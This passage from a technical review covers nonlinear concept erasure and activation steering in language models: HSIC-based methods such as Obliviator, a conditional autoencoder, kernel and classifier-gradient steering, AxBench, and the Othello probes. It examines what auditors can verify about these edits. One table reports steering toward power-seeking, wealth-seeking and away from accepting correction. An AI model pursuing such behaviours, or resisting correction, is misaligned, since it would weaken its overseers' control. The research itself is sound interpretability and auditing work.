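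| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial reader | Gaussian reader | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Equal mix of five kernels | 49 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Accuracy varied widely around the averages for the same kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, it rose from 49% to 89% as the kernel narrowed, and for polynomial kernels it ranged from 49% to 93%. Since the projected features revealed almost nothing, these leaks must come from the approximate kernel or from mapping back to activation space. Yet the relative squared error of that mapping averaged only 1.8%.

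The erasure gave almost no protection against other nonlinear kernels. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, even another polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the team had used for the erasure, and mixing the kernels didn't help. The edit did little damage to other information, as would be expected of an edit that left most of the gender information in place. On BERT's representations of biographies, a classifier trained after the erasure predicted professions with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 76.9% before.

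Mapping the features perfectly back to activation space would not have solved this. When the classes have the same mean feature vector after the projection, no linear reader of those features can beat a constant guess, by the argument behind LEACE. That argument does not cover a reader that multiplies two features together or a linear reader of a different kernel's features. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped to find one kernel whose feature space contained everything about gender, but they concluded that their results did not support this.

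### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Kernelised erasure computes an activation's features and then edits them. A much stronger condition is to edit the activation first and require the features of the edited activation to have the same mean in every class. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are characteristic, meaning that different distributions always have different mean features. With such a kernel, the edited activations must have the same distribution in every class, so no classifier of any kind could use them to tell the classes apart.

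The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far a state $Z$ is from this condition. It is the covariance between the features of the state and the features of the concept $C$, with all entries squared and added up:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C) = \lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\Phi(Z), \Psi(C)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\Psi$ is the feature map for the concept. If it has one coordinate per class, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, HSIC becomes

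$$\sum_c p_c^2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $p_c$ is the frequency of class $c$, $\mu_c$ its mean feature vector and $\mu$ the overall mean. With the identity as feature map, setting this sum to zero is the LEACE condition.

From $n$ examples, the usual estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of states, $L$ does the same for the labels, and $H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when examples with similar states tend to have the same label. In the two-coordinate example, let the label be +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and let $L$ hold products of labels. With the plain dot product as the kernel for states, the estimate is zero. With the squared dot product, any two of the four states have a kernel value of 4 if their labels match and 0 if they don't,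 and the estimate is 32/16 = 2.

A population HSIC of zero means full independence if both kernels are characteristic. On a finite sample, the estimate is usually above zero even for independent variables, so an auditor has to compare it with estimates from shuffled labels. Small values are also hard to interpret. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that shrinking every state by the same factor drives HSIC towards zero, although the shrinking is invertible and removes no information. Methods that train against HSIC therefore rescale each state to a fixed length first.

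Such methods also usually save memory by replacing the Gaussian kernel with a finite list of random features, between 1,500 and about 16,000 in the two methods below. A finite list can't be characteristic for continuous states, because many different distributions have the same averages for those features. Even a training penalty of exactly zero would therefore not prove independence.

### The two steps of Obliviator

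Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC in a method that removes a concept gradually, over several rounds. Let $X$ be the original activation and $X_i$ the input to round $i$. Each round begins by training a small encoder network, whose output is $Z$, to minimise

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

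The first term penalises dependence on the concept. The other terms reward dependence on the original activation, the round's input and, if provided, a task label $Y$. The $\tau$s set the weight of each reward.

The method then fixes the encoder and refines its output by solving an eigenvalue problem. It considers only functions of $Z$ that have zero covariance with the concept on the sample, and selects those that vary most closely with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$. Their values become the input to the next round. By itself, this refinement is a linear erasure in feature space, with the weakness that Ravfogel and colleagues found. It is meant to make useful information easier for the next encoder to keep. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the rounds or the refinement, gender accuracy stopped falling before it reached chance, whether the encoder had one hidden layer or four.

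Obliviator avoids the pre-image problem by not mapping its output back to activation space. It outputs a new list of features, usually of a different length, which the later layers of the language model can't use. An auditor therefore has no displacement to inspect, and the method can protect only vectors that someone passes to a separate classifier.

### The cost of protection

Each round leaves an intermediate result, so Akbari and colleagues could plot task accuracy against concept accuracy as erasure progressed. They used short biographies labelled by profession and gender (Bias in Bios), and two sets of tweets labelled by race, one also labelled by sentiment and the other by whether the tweet mentions another user. The comparison included INLP, an adversarial method, a kernel version of SAL, and two methods that spread representations out while mixing the groups. One was KRaM, from *Robust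 Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023).

On BERT's original activations, without task labels, the best earlier method left accuracy at predicting the erased attribute 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset. With task labels and a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, it left accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator reached chance in both settings and had higher task accuracy at every level of leakage. Most of its computation went into removing the last few points of accuracy above chance. On the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

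Erasure reduced task accuracy less when the eraser could use task labels, and the loss was smaller still on larger language models. With profession labels and activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, erasing gender until it could be predicted no better than chance reduced accuracy at predicting profession only slightly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off on a dataset reflects how a particular model entangles two properties, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

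Erasing an attribute can also reduce task accuracy more when the two are correlated in the data. In one experiment on tweets, the team varied how closely race and sentiment were associated, and each time reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 55%. With no association, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger loss to a biased estimate of HSIC, but part of it may be unavoidable, as with the chest tubes. Happy tweets make up 80% of one racial group's tweets and 20% of the other's, so if the test data have the same skew, a sentiment prediction independent of race can be right at most 70% of the time.

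Akbari and colleagues had an experience similar to Elazar and Goldberg's. Neural networks trained to recover the concept from a single encoder's output did no better than chance, but a classifier with a narrow Gaussian kernel recovered it with about 80% accuracy. When the team refined the same output with the eigenvalue step and trained the networks again, the networks matched the kernel classifier. The original output had contained the concept in a form that was hard for the networks to learn from. The team therefore reported the highest accuracy achieved by any of three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers.

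### Limits on perfect erasure

Some loss may be unavoidable even for an ideal eraser. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a bound for a simplified case, with a finite set of possible activations that each belong to exactly one concept group. If the edited state $Z$ depends only on the activation $X$ and is independent of the concept $C$, then

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid C) \leq H(X \mid C)$$

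The eraser can keep at most the information that the activation contains beyond the concept.

Whether an edit can reach this bound depends on how activations are distributed within each group. Suppose one group has activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the other has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and both activations in each group are equally likely. An edit can send $a_1$ and $b_1$ to one output and $a_2$ and $b_2$ to another. The output is then independent of the group and keeps one bit of information, which is the maximum. The same construction works whenever the groups have the same probabilities up to relabelling. In general, the edit has to apply a different rule to each group, so it must be able to distinguish the groups.

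Now let $b_1$ have probability 0.9 and $b_2$ only 0.1. The only deterministic edit that hides the group perfectly sends every activation to the same output, which destroys all the information in the activations. Random edits can do better. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses them for unequal groups but states that they fall short of the bound. They do so only when the number of outputs is limited. In this example, three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are enough to reach the bound. The edit sends $a_1$ to the first and $b_2$ to the third, splits $a_2$ between the second and third, and splits $b_1$ between the first and second. Both groups then produce the same output frequencies, and anyone who knows the group can work out the activation from the output.

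All of this requires knowing how the activations in each group are distributed. The paper estimates these distributions from samples for real embeddings, and its proof of perfect erasure doesn't cover such estimates. It reports that its method still leaked less than LEACE, INLP and three nonlinear methods when erasing gender from GloVe embeddings and religion from OpenAI text embeddings.

### The conditional autoencoder and its theorem

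In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler way to preserve information. An encoder $e$ turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$. A decoder $d$ then receives both the code and the concept label $c$ and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c) \rVert^2$$

plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C)$. Because the decoder is told the concept, the code doesn't need to contain it. Anything else the decoder needs must be in the code. Obliviator, by contrast, rewards a high HSIC with the original activation, and a higher HSIC doesn't always mean more information.

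The theorem assumes that every activation has the form $X = f(U, C)$, where $U$ is all the other content. Nobody observes $U$. The function $f$ is one-to-one, so the activation determines both $U$ and $C$, and $U$ is independent of $C$. Now suppose that training has achieved two things: the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly, and the code $Z$ is independent of the concept over the whole population. Then

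$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) = H(U)$$

The paper proves that, for discrete variables, the code contains as much information as all the content other than the concept, and that no deterministic code independent of the concept can retain more.

Since $Z$ depends only on $X$ and is independent of $C$, the information it keeps about $X$ is $I(X;Z \mid C) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C)$. Perfect reconstruction makes $H(X \mid Z, C)$ zero. Given the concept $C$, the activation $X$ and $U$ determine each other, so $H(X \mid C) = H(U \mid C)$, which equals $H(U)$ because $U$ and $C$ are independent.

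The theorem assumes protection against nonlinear readers, although Simai and colleagues present that protection as a guarantee. One of its conditions is that the code is independent of the concept, and by definition no reader can recover the concept from such a code. The theorem adds that the code loses nothing else. It does not show that training will reach either condition.

Both conditions can hold together because $U$ and $C$ are independent. Independence implies that the groups have the same distribution up to relabelling, so a code equal to $U$ would meet both conditions. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5 in one group and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, no deterministic code could meet both.

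### Results on biographies and in simulation

The team compared the autoencoder with Obliviator, KRaM, INLP and other methods, including *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which aligns the groups' distributions. On Bias in Bios, always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% accuracy. The table gives approximate profession accuracies, in per cent, at similar levels of gender leakage. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder never uses these labels.

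| Activations from | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

A classifier predicts professions from the unedited BERT activations with 80.5% accuracy. The autoencoder therefore loses about 6 points, while Obliviator loses about 20 or more. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss measured on BERT came from the method, not the activations. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

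Simai and colleagues also tested data that violate the assumption that the other content is independent of the concept. They generated activations of 16 numbers from three random content values and a concept with four classes. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how strongly the concept depended on the first content value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A neural network trained to predict the concept from the code stayed near chance, 25%, for every value of $\alpha$. The first content value became gradually harder to recover from the code as $\alpha$ increased, though most of it was still recoverable at $\alpha = 0.5$. The other two values remained almost fully recoverable throughout. In this test, the concept depended on only one of three known values, but in a language model the dependence could involve any part of the activation.

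### What an auditor can check on finite data

The conditions of the theorem differ in how far data can test them:

| Condition | What finite data can show |
|---|---|
| The decoder rebuilds every activation | The size of the error on new activations |
| The code is independent of the concept | A violation, but never that the condition holds |
| The activation determines the concept and the other content | Whether some reader can predict the concept perfectly; the rest is an assumption |
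| The other content is independent of the concept | Nothing directly, since nobody observes that content; it is an assumption |

Simai and colleagues tested whether the codes were independent of race on the two sets of tweets. They computed the exact HSIC on new data and compared it with the values from 500 random shufflings of the labels, using a threshold that independent data would exceed in about one test in 20. With 1,000 tweets per test, they rejected independence in none of 20 tests. With 5,000, they rejected it in 13 of 20 on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. The codes therefore depended weakly on race, but an auditor with only 1,000 tweets would have missed the dependence. For unedited BERT activations, every test rejected independence, even with 1,000 tweets.

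The accuracy of predicting race from the code also depended on the prediction method. For one of the tweet datasets, where chance is 50.1%, a neural network reached 52.9% accuracy, and a method that looks up the most similar stored examples reached 57.3%.

The paper extends the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, someone with the code and the concept can recover the other content with an average squared error of at most $L^2\varepsilon$. The constant $L$ limits how much the other content can change when the activation changes slightly. Because $L$ depends on the unknown function $f$, an auditor has to assume a value for it. The paper gives no similar bound on how much a slightly dependent code can leak.

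As with sparse autoencoders, even a small reconstruction error can matter once the edited state goes back into a model. A code of 512 numbers can't replace an activation directly, but the decoder can turn it into one. If the decoder uses the same concept label for every input, its output depends only on the code, so it reveals no more about the concept than the code does. The team tried this with toxicity as the concept. As Qwen2.5-7B generated text, they replaced its final-layer states with states decoded as non-toxic. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. It rose in much the same way when they decoded each state with its own label, so the damage came from the reconstruction. With a code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, perplexity was 10.9.

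Some information about toxicity also survived the edit. New classifiers given the states decoded with the 512-number code were 77.1% accurate at detecting whether the original prompt was toxic, compared with 86.8% before the edit and 50% for guessing. The prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so removing all information about toxicity would also mean removing much of what the text is about.

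## Steering with vectors, kernels and learned functions

A steering edit has to produce a particular behaviour, unlike an erasure. The simplest kind, difference-in-means steering, is also the easiest to audit. It adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations for the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, so anyone can print out the single displacement it makes. More flexible edits often steer better, but the gains vary widely between behaviours and models, and at least one gain disappears when the flexible edit and difference-in-means are both applied at every layer.

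### One vector for every input

There is a good theoretical reason for choosing this vector, which Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out. Suppose an edit $s$ changes only the states $H$ that show the unwanted behaviour, and has to move their mean from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, the mean of the wanted states. Among affine edits, none has a smaller mean squared displacement than adding $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. A mean of squared lengths is never less than the squared length of the mean, so

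$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s(H) - H\rVert^2 \;\geq\; \lVert \mathbb{E}[s(H) - H]\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0\rVert^2$$

and the fixed vector reaches this minimum. The argument never uses the fact that $s$ is affine, so no kernel or neural network can match the two means with a smaller edit either. But it concerns only the means. It also assumes that the edit leaves the wanted states alone, while in practice people usually add the vector to every state.

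A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Joschka Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigates why, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. Each question gives a pair of activations, one per answer, and the steering vector is the mean of the differences within pairs. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that a fixed vector fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The experiments use only fixed vectors, so they don't show whether a more flexible edit would succeed on the same datasets. Seven ways of wording the training prompts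 gave vectors with distinctly different directions but similar effects, which is a reason not to treat any one vector as the model's representation of a behaviour.

Billa predicts success from the logit lens (the model's own output layer, applied early). Across 24 simple two-answer concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of a difference-in-means vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77, while concepts such as odd and even numbers typically moved by less than 0.01. Billa distinguishes three cases:

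- If even an MLP probe can't find the answer in the state, no steering method will work at that layer.
- If the MLP can find it but the lens can't, a fixed vector fails, and a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If the lens can find it, a fixed vector is enough.

Nadaf's ten cases of successful steering where the lens found nothing are exceptions to this rule.

Billa explains the correlation by noting that these vectors worked in late layers. A displacement there reaches the output layer with little change, so its effect is roughly what the output layer computes from the displacement alone. This matters to an auditor because such a vector can raise the score of the word "Europe" directly, without changing anything the model has computed about continents.

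### Matching the spread as well as the mean

After a fixed shift, the moved states have the right mean but keep their old spread. Singh and colleagues also derived the smallest affine edit that matches both the mean and the covariance:

$$s(h) = A(h - \mu_0) + \mu_1, \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the unwanted and wanted states. In one dimension, $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations. If the unwanted states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the wanted states have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the edit sends $x$ to $2x + 3$. A state at 1 moves by 4 and a state at −1 moves by 2, where a fixed vector would move both by 3. If the covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and the edit becomes the fixed vector again. Difference-in-means steering therefore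 assumes equal covariances without stating it, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out.

For activations of 2,304 numbers, $A$ has about 2.7 million independent entries, and the displacement can point in any direction. $A$ is still one linear rule, which an auditor can analyse without running the model. The complete edit is not affine, however, because it also includes a rule for selecting which states to change. In an experiment on short biographies, Singh and colleagues selected states with a neural network with 128 hidden units, which recognised the gender of the person described with 96.8% accuracy. During text generation, they edited a state only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. If two nearly identical states fall on opposite sides of that boundary, only one is edited, so the selection rule needs its own audit.

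The full map had a larger effect than the mean shift. A classifier using Llama 2 7B's representations of the biographies recognised women's and men's professions at different rates. The gap was 0.143 before any edit, 0.139 after the mean shift and 0.085 after the full map, while accuracy on professions stayed between 78% and 80%. The shift reduced GPT-2 Large's measured probability of toxic output from 25% to 16%, and the full map reduced it to 9%, but perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the full map. DExperts, which relies on fine-tuned models, reached a toxicity probability of 2% with a perplexity of 27.2, so neither affine edit was close to the best available method.

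The full map also changes any unrelated property whose spread differs between the two groups. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a different affine edit that switches one concept to another while minimising changes outside the directions linked to the concept.

### One direction with a learned strength

A cheaper way to make an edit depend on the input is to keep the direction fixed and vary only the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use

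$$h + (c^\top h + c_0)\,d$$

at every layer. The direction $d$ comes from a probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts. The vector $c$ and offset $c_0$ come from training on ten examples of the wanted output, with the language model itself frozen. With two classes, LEACE has exactly this form, except that a formula sets its strength, so the displacement at each layer is just as easy to describe.

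They tested this on eleven tasks, such as writing C++ when the prompt doesn't name a language, translating, and reasoning step by step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Strength | Direction | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | From a probe | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Learned | From a probe | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
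| Fixed | Random | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Learned | Random | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Learned | A single coordinate | 47.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 |

Along the probe's direction, a learned strength scored 8 to 21 points higher than a fixed one. Part of this gain may come from varying the strength by layer rather than by input, since the fixed strength is the same at every layer. The gain was largest for avoiding repetition and for step-by-step mathematics, where accuracy rose from 42% to 76%. A fixed strength was just as good for making text more positive and slightly better for making it pompous.

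The rows for random directions are more troubling for an auditor. On Qwen, a learned strength along a random direction beat a fixed strength along the meaningful one. Ten examples can hardly teach a model C++, so the ability must come from the network. But when the strength is learned, the edit's success is not evidence that the network responded to the concept $d$ represents, since a random direction works nearly as well on several tasks. A fixed strength along a random direction did much worse, so a fixed vector is a more informative test of a direction.

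Hsu and colleagues also measured how steering towards one task affected the others. The damage depended heavily on the target task, and steering with a learned strength was consistently among the least harmful methods.

### Curves from a polynomial kernel

All the edits so far move a state along a straight line or by a linear rule. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead maps activations into the feature space of a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3 and keeps the few directions there with the most variance. It then computes a difference of means as usual in this reduced space. To steer a state $x$, the method maps it to reduced features $\phi(x)$, adds $\alpha$ times the unit steering direction $\hat z$, and maps the result back with an approximate inverse $\psi$.

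The approximate inverse is the pre-image problem again, but here the damage is smaller. Raval and colleagues compute what the inverse loses when they don't steer at all, $x - \psi(\phi(x))$, and add it back. The displacement is therefore

$$\psi\big(\phi(x) + \alpha \hat z\big) - \psi\big(\phi(x)\big)$$

which is zero when $\alpha$ is zero. This is the same precaution as keeping the reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder edit. The step $\alpha\hat z$ is the same for every input, yet the length and direction of the displacement in the original space both vary.

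The table compares the method with difference-in-means steering on two small models. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, vector | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, vector | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
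| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball is ahead in ten of the sixteen comparisons and the vector in five. The jump from 2.1 to 93.4 is large, but the vector barely changed any of the four multiple-choice behaviours on Phi, which could be due to either curvature or an unsuitable layer.

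Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to the curved shape of activation space. In simulations on spheres, their method stayed closer to the data than a vector did as curvature increased. Their measurement on real activations is less convincing. They divide the length of the shortest path, measured through an autoencoder's decoder, by the straight-line distance between the two codes, and treat any ratio other than 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But a flat decoder that doubles every length would also give a ratio other than 1, namely 2.

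Work on images suggests that curvature matters mainly for large changes. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fits a curve through an image generator's activations as an attribute such as hair curliness increases. Over the full range, the nonlinear part accounts for 25% of the variation for curliness and 14% for facial expression, and these shares shrink over narrower ranges. Displacements predicted from the curves had an average cosine of 0.55 with the actual ones, compared with 0.37 for a linear model, but this still leaves most of the displacement unexplained.

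### The kernel update in one dimension

Abdullaev and colleagues avoid the inverse altogether by moving the activation itself uphill on a kernel score. With unwanted activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and wanted activations $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the score of a state $x$ is

$$\Pi(x) = \frac1m\sum_j k(x, b_j) - \frac1n\sum_i k(x, a_i)$$

For the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, differentiating with respect to $x$ gives $k(x,y)(y-x)/\sigma^2$, which points from $x$ towards $y$. The gradient of the score is therefore

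$$\nabla\Pi(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[\frac1m\sum_j k(x,b_j)(b_j - x) - \frac1n\sum_i k(x,a_i)(a_i - x)\Big]$$

Take activations with a single coordinate, one source at 0, two targets at −2 and 2, and $\sigma = 1$. The targets average to 0, so the difference in means is zero and a fixed vector does nothing. The kernel gradient is

$$\Pi'(x) = \tfrac12\Big[(2-x)\,e^{-(x-2)^2/2} - (2+x)\,e^{-(x+2)^2/2}\Big] + x\,e^{-x^2/2}$$

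At $x = 0.5$, the target at 2 contributes 0.24, the target at −2 contributes −0.05, and the source contributes 0.44 by pushing the state away, for a total of about +0.63. At $x = -0.5$, the total is about −0.63 by symmetry, so the same edit pushes two nearby inputs in opposite directions.

With a preset step length of 1.5, the states at 0.5 and −0.5 move exactly onto the targets at 2 and −2. A state at 0.01 also moves by the full 1.5, even though its gradient is only about 0.014, and a state at −0.01 moves just as far the other way. A state at 0 doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero. A state already on the target at 2 moves to 3.5, because the source still repels it weakly and the step has a fixed length.

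An auditor who tested only states between 0 and 2 would describe this edit as a push of 1.5 to the right. The push reverses for states just below zero, but the auditor couldn't tell that from the recorded displacements. The formula shows the reversal, but with 2,304 coordinates and hundreds of stored activations, nobody can find every such boundary by inspection. The auditor has to check the displacement input by input, and even closely spaced tests don't guarantee that the edit acts the same way on the inputs between them.

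The example also shows that the kernel can detect differences between distributions with the same mean, which a difference in means cannot. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so its score is zero everywhere only if the source and target distributions are identical.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards. They used a system prompt to discourage each behaviour, then measured the probability that the steered model gave the answer matching that behaviour to a multiple-choice question. They also measured general ability on five standard benchmarks. The table gives both averages in per cent. The third row shows the method from *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, which divides each set of activations into clusters.

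| Edit | Gemma-2-9B, behaviour | Gemma-2-9B, general ability | Mistral 7B, behaviour | Mistral 7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Difference in means | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| Clusters | 84.4 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.5 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
| Best kernel for each behaviour | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

On Mistral, using validation questions to choose a kernel for each behaviour gains 15 points over the fixed vector and does less damage to general ability. On Gemma, it gains 3 points and does slightly more damage than the fixed vector. Every edit in the table lowers general ability by 7 to 15 points, which is more than most of the differences between the methods. The choice of layer also matters a great deal. When the team searched only two layers instead of all of them, the Gaussian kernel averaged 49% on the same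 six behaviours.

They also steered FLUX.1, an image generator, towards a "cyberpunk" style. The kernel edit produced a more recognisable style at most steering strengths than a method based on means, and the pictures still matched their original prompts.

### Gradients through a trained classifier

K-Steering replaces the kernel score with the scores of a trained classifier. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, whose classes are tones or debating styles. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so the edit would be a fixed vector.

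The classifier's hidden units are ReLUs, so its scores are linear in the state as long as the same units are active. One gradient step adds one of a finite set of vectors, and the set of active units determines which. An auditor can compute the exact vector for any input but cannot list all the possible vectors, because 512 units have far too many combinations.

In the main experiment, K-Steering had a larger effect than difference-in-means steering and a third method in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, with one tie and one loss to difference in means. Oozeer and colleagues measured the effect with another classifier of the same design, applied to the model's final layer. This gives K-Steering an advantage, because its edits follow the gradient of a similar classifier. As a check, they took the combinations where K-Steering and difference in means differed most and had a language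 model judge the text. It chose K-Steering in 10 cases and difference in means in 5.

When both methods edited all layers at once, the advantage disappeared. Across six pairs of debating styles, each method won twice and they tied twice. K-Steering did, however, preserve other abilities better. On 171 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.3% with or without K-Steering, and between 52.8% and 55.5% with difference-in-means vectors.

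### Low-rank edits and the AxBench ranking

*ReFT* (2024) trains low-rank edits directly on examples of the wanted output, without an intermediate classifier or score. Training can settle on any displacement that makes that output likely, which weakens the connection between the edit and any concept. Hsu and colleagues trained rank-1 edits from the ReFT family and then used the learned directions as concept detectors. On Qwen2.5-7B, these directions averaged 69% accuracy across layers, compared with 66% for random directions and 96% for the probe directions. An auditor can know the exact direction of such an edit without knowing what it represents.

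*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ranks steering methods on a common test. The test uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and each method has to make the model include a concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

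Prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means vectors. Of the edits to activations, only a new rank-1 version of ReFT was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. This method measures how strongly each token's state points along a trained direction, averages the largest of these values over the text, and adds the direction, scaled by that average, to every state. It is nearly as easy to audit as a fixed vector, because it shifts every state in a text by the same amount along a known direction.

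Later work has revised the ranking in places. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoder features did badly because their labels were poor. They relabelled features using the tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. The features then came close to LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they showed that some features steer well, but an arbitrary concept may not have such a feature. With only ten examples available, the learned strengths of Hsu and colleagues beat both LoRA and ReFT on three of four models, but lost to both on the smallest model.

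Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the behaviour. Prompting also leaves no question of whether an edit or the network produced the effect, because the network itself computes every activation after the prompt.

### The Othello case

The choice of labels can make an edit seem to need a nonlinear method. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes were much better than linear probes at reading from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. To change a disc in the model's internal record of the board, the researchers adjusted the activation by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe until the probe's output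 matched the new colour. The model's predicted moves then changed to fit the altered board.

Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, as the earlier work had done. With the new labels, linear probes worked well, and adding a vector was enough to change the model's internal representation of the board.

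The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let the second be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when the two coordinates agree, so no linear probe can detect whether it is black. Turning an opponent's disc into the player's own always adds 2 to the first coordinate, but turning a white disc black adds 2 on black's turns and subtracts 2 on white's. The second edit therefore looks input-dependent even though the underlying representation is linear.

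A flexible edit that works better than a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a concept nonlinearly, because the same result would follow if people had described the concept in different terms from the ones the model uses. The first Othello experiment was still useful because it showed, before anyone had found the simpler description, that the model used its record of the board.

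### The case for the weakest edit

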